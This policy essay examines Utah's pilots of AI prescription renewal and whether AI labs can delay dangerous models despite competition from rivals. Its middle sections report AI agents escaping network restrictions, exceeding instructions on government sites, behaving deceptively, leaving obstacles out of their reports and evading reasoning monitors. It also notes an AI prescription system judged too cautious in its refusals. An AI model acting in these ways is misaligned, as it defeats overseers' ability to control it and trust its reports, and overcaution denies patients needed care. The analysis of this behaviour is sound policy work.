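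### What Utah's first pilot found

Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar plan, in which doctors would check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. Results from the first five months came out in May 2026, so some evidence did arrive on time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations.

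The company's data sheet also gives a higher figure, 97 percent, for cases in which either the first or a second doctor agreed. The second doctor looked only at cases the first had not approved, so this procedure could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also have sent some approved renewals to a second doctor. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, though the state has started an independent review.

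The data also showed that when the system declined to renew a prescription, doctors thought it was too cautious 31 percent of the time. A patient who can't get a blood pressure drug renewed may also be harmed, and a company that counted only wrong approvals would miss that harm.

In April, the state's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, saying it had learned of the program only after it was running. The state kept the pilot going but formed a working group with the board and involved board members in planning the acne pilot.

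### An approval that expires

Utah's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), ends the company's permission after 12 months unless the parties extend it. If the evidence is late, Nolla has to ask for more time. Accelerated approval doesn't expire automatically, so when Sarepta's evidence on eteplirsen was late, the company could keep selling the drug until the FDA acted.

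Congress could also give accelerated approvals an expiry date. This would give companies a strong incentive to finish their trials, but it would sometimes be harsh, since a trial can fall behind because a better comparison drug appeared or too few patients have the disease. Patients doing well on the drug would then lose it for reasons unrelated to how well it works. An automatic extension for companies that had met their enrollment targets would prevent most such cases.

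The contract also forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the system causes, and it provides for auditors vetted by the state. It includes an explicit statement that Utah is not endorsing the product. Nolla therefore has to bear some of the cost of mistakes while the evidence is still coming in, unlike a company whose customers have signed away their right to sue.

Federal law is less settled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene in the earlier refill pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

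Utah has also signed contracts with two large health systems and several companies to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, sees the lack of proof that such tools work as a bigger obstacle for the industry than policy.

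Utah is already drafting permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a proposal from November 24 that would define "meaningful review" as a licensed professional evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Only the first 100 acne patients are getting a review that meets this definition.

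## Whether rivals would go ahead anyway

The commercial and national-security arguments for speed both rely on the factual claim that if one company or country holds back, others will go ahead, so holding back achieves nothing. That is true only if a rival is close behind, is willing to release something about as dangerous, and would not slow down even if others did.

Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that a rival is close, 60 percent sure that it would release an equally dangerous model, and 70 percent sure that it would never slow down. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 34 percent. A rival willing to release a dangerous model is probably also less likely to slow down, which would raise the figure, but the figure can't exceed 60 percent, the probability of the least likely of the three.

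### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. A leading American company that waits even a few weeks can therefore expect a rival to catch up or pull ahead.

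China is further behind. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. Those data seem to end around December 2025. A newer comparison from Epoch AI covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of them have been four months, or eight points, behind the best closed models on average. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so four months is probably a better estimate of China's current lag.

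Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes instead that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has closed almost completely. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent. A gap that small conflicts less than it seems to with a seven-month lag, because a small difference in scores can take many months to close. At 14 points a year, seven months of progress is about eight points, or 5 percent of GPT-5's score.

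The estimated gap also depends on the method, because companies release models in jumps. Suppose a Chinese model scores 152 today, and the leading American models scored 150 ten months ago and 155 six months ago. The gap is ten months if measured from the weaker American model and six if measured from the stronger one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines through each side's results. In this example, a straight line between the two American models would put the gap at 8.4 months.

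If China is four months behind, a two-week pause uses up about an eighth of the American lead, and a six-week delay about a third. Three six-week delays in a row would use up all of it. These figures apply only if development stops during the delay. A company that keeps training new models while it tests a finished one loses sales but still makes technical progress. Releasing a model can also help rivals catch up, because they can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2.

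### Whether they would release something as dangerous

A rival with an equally capable model may still choose not to offer all its capabilities to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reserve their best hacking models for vetted users, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that when Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos to the public in June, an executive said the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

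Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares that summer to a yellow-flag period in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The companies had no formal agreement, though, and Siegler mentions less flattering explanations. They may have wanted to shut out competitors, cut spending before selling shares, or save scarce computing power.

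Whatever their motives, the three companies best able to sell advanced hacking tools to everyone chose not to. It is more plausible that open-weight developers would release such tools. If their lag in hacking is also about four months, withholding a hacking model still has a real benefit, because it gives defenders roughly that long to repair their systems before attackers can download something similar.

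### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was the first time it had stopped any development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company's framework required a pause once it judged that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI seems to have kept a commitment it made in advance, even while competing with other developers.

OpenAI also wrote that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many research tasks were still on hold when it published its post on August 18. Automated monitors now watch models during training, using about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they watch. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI also began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training,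 when a model can already do damage inside the company.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Altman said it had taken "some extra time" to meet the company's safety standards, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. The public version refused advanced hacking tasks such as writing code to exploit a flaw.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a closed test environment got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Five days later, OpenAI paused training again and said it would abandon the training run involved, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to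 have to "hit pause" again.

The Chinese report says that Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and suspended nonessential training. But Anthropic was responding to break-ins by its own models, so this doesn't show that it would slow down because OpenAI had.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model was often deceptive and went beyond its assignments without checking back.

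*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. This improvement was closely related to the fault, because an agent that keeps trying when blocked is more useful but also more likely to get around a barrier someone put there on purpose.

Over the next seven weeks, OpenAI and its rivals kept introducing other models.

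| Date (2026) | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| September 28 | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 12 | Meta | Introduced Muse Wonder |
| October 26 | OpenAI | Published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra |
| October 28 | Google | Opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 17 | OpenAI | Published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra |
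| November 18 | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks |

These releases show that rivals did not stop when OpenAI did, but not that they sped up to take advantage. Preparing a model takes months, so work on most of these models must have been well advanced by September 28.

OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2 Astra, but the model's own behavior had improved less. According to Mowshowitz, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since a test is less reliable when the model recognizes it. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already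 released, so they can't show whether GPT-6.2 fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1.

One reading of the episode is that OpenAI could hold back without losing much. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and nobody beat that model's score on Epoch's index until November 9. OpenAI lost some sales and prestige by shelving the next version, but its customers still had a leading model to use.

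A more skeptical reading is that the restraint was brief because of the race. If OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, customers waited an extra two and a half to seven weeks for a better Astra. The version they got was not clearly better behaved than the one they already had, and it arrived about a week after Anthropic took the lead. OpenAI could hardly have prepared the launch in a week, but it may have expected a rival to catch up by then.

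The first reading explains September well, and the second may explain why the wait was so short. Either way, OpenAI's decision disproves the strongest version of the claim, that no company facing competition can hold back a finished model. It is much weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if it were six months behind, or if fixing the problem took a year.

### Talks between the United States and China

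Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met twice in the fall of 2026. Condon reports that they agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and intended to stay ahead.

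A large lead is actually a reason to think that the United States can afford some caution, as Amodei argues in his November essay.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to a column by Catherine Thorbecke (2026), Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

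None of these commitments requires either country to delay a model. A channel for reporting incidents could still make a later agreement easier, because a government that hears about its rival's accidents has more reason to believe that the rival is worried too. But without some way to check, such as inspecting large data centers, neither government could rely on the other to slow down.

### Competition law and joint delays

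American companies that agree to delay new products risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Good intentions are not a reliable defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous, cut-price engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

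The law still leaves companies several options. Each company can decide on its own to wait, even if it hopes others will follow. Companies can lobby together for a rule that binds them all, and a federal statute can require or permit what companies can't agree to privately. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A shared testing standard would probably be easier to defend than a shared launch date, since a company that passed the tests early could still release early. Companies that want to coordinate therefore have good reason to involve the government, but the law isn't a good reason for an individual company to refuse to wait.

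### The vaccine makers' pledge of September 2020

In 2020, nine drug companies promised not to cut corners in the race for a COVID-19 vaccine. That summer, Trump had repeatedly suggested that a vaccine could be ready before the November 3 election. In an emergency, the FDA can authorize a product that "may be effective", a much lower standard than substantial evidence. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, had told the *Financial Times* that he was willing to consider authorizing a vaccine before the final trials were complete. Russia had already approved Sputnik V, and China was giving experimental vaccines to selected groups.

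On September 8, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed a public pledge to seek approval or emergency authorization only after a large, final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The trial also had to meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA.

The companies kept their pledge. Pfizer and BioNTech were the first to apply for authorization in the United States, on November 20, after a trial of about 43,000 people. Eight people in the vaccine group had caught COVID-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. The FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11.

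The FDA made the promise much easier to keep. On October 6, after a White House delay, it published guidance asking every company to follow at least half of its trial participants for two months after their last dose. No leading company could meet that condition before the election, so none could gain by applying early with weaker data. AI developers had no such assurance in June 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the government asked OpenAI that month to clear GPT-5.6's users customer by customer. If officials negotiate each release separately, a company can't count on its rivals facing the same test.

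The companies also gave up fairly little by keeping the pledge. The largest trials were already running, and the wait would last only weeks. The US government had ordered doses from several companies in advance, so a company that finished second could still make a great deal of money. All of them needed the public to trust vaccines, and a scandal at one company could have hurt the rest. Some or all of them might have waited even without a pledge, so its success is only modest evidence that promises between rivals work.

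Russia and China went ahead with vaccines on thin safety evidence, and the nine companies did not follow. Any faults in those vaccines mostly endangered people outside the United States, whereas a foreign AI model can be used to attack an American hospital. An AI pledge among American companies would protect the public less than the vaccine pledge did, so long as foreign developers stayed outside it, though it would still cover the companies with the most capable models.

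### Observations that would test the claim

The simplest test is to measure how long other companies take to release a model with the withheld ability. A company that holds back a model could give auditors a sealed set of tasks that the model can do and public models can't. The auditors would try the tasks on every major release. If another company's public model could do them within a month, the claim that rivals would go ahead anyway would look right for that ability. If none could do them for a year, holding back would have achieved a good deal.

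Outside testers could check whether rivals would release something as dangerous as GPT-6.1 Astra by taking the tests it failed and running them on the models that Google, Meta and Anthropic released that fall. If those models did just as badly, OpenAI's customers could have switched to a product with the same risk, and shelving Astra protected few of them. If those models did clearly better, OpenAI kept a product more dangerous than its rivals' off the market.

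It is harder to tell whether rivals respond to one another, because companies rarely publish their plans. Auditors could keep a confidential record of planned launch dates and testing periods, then check whether these changed after a competitor announced a delay. Earlier launch dates or shorter tests would support the claim that rivals would go ahead anyway, while longer tests would count against it. Researchers could also track whether China's lag shrinks after an American slowdown, and whether Chinese companies begin to withhold dangerous models themselves.

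The most revealing test would be a direct offer from one company to delay its next model for 60 days of outside testing if its main rivals accepted the same terms under government supervision. A rival that refused would show that it did mean to go ahead anyway. If they all accepted, their main reason for not delaying would have been the belief that nobody else would.
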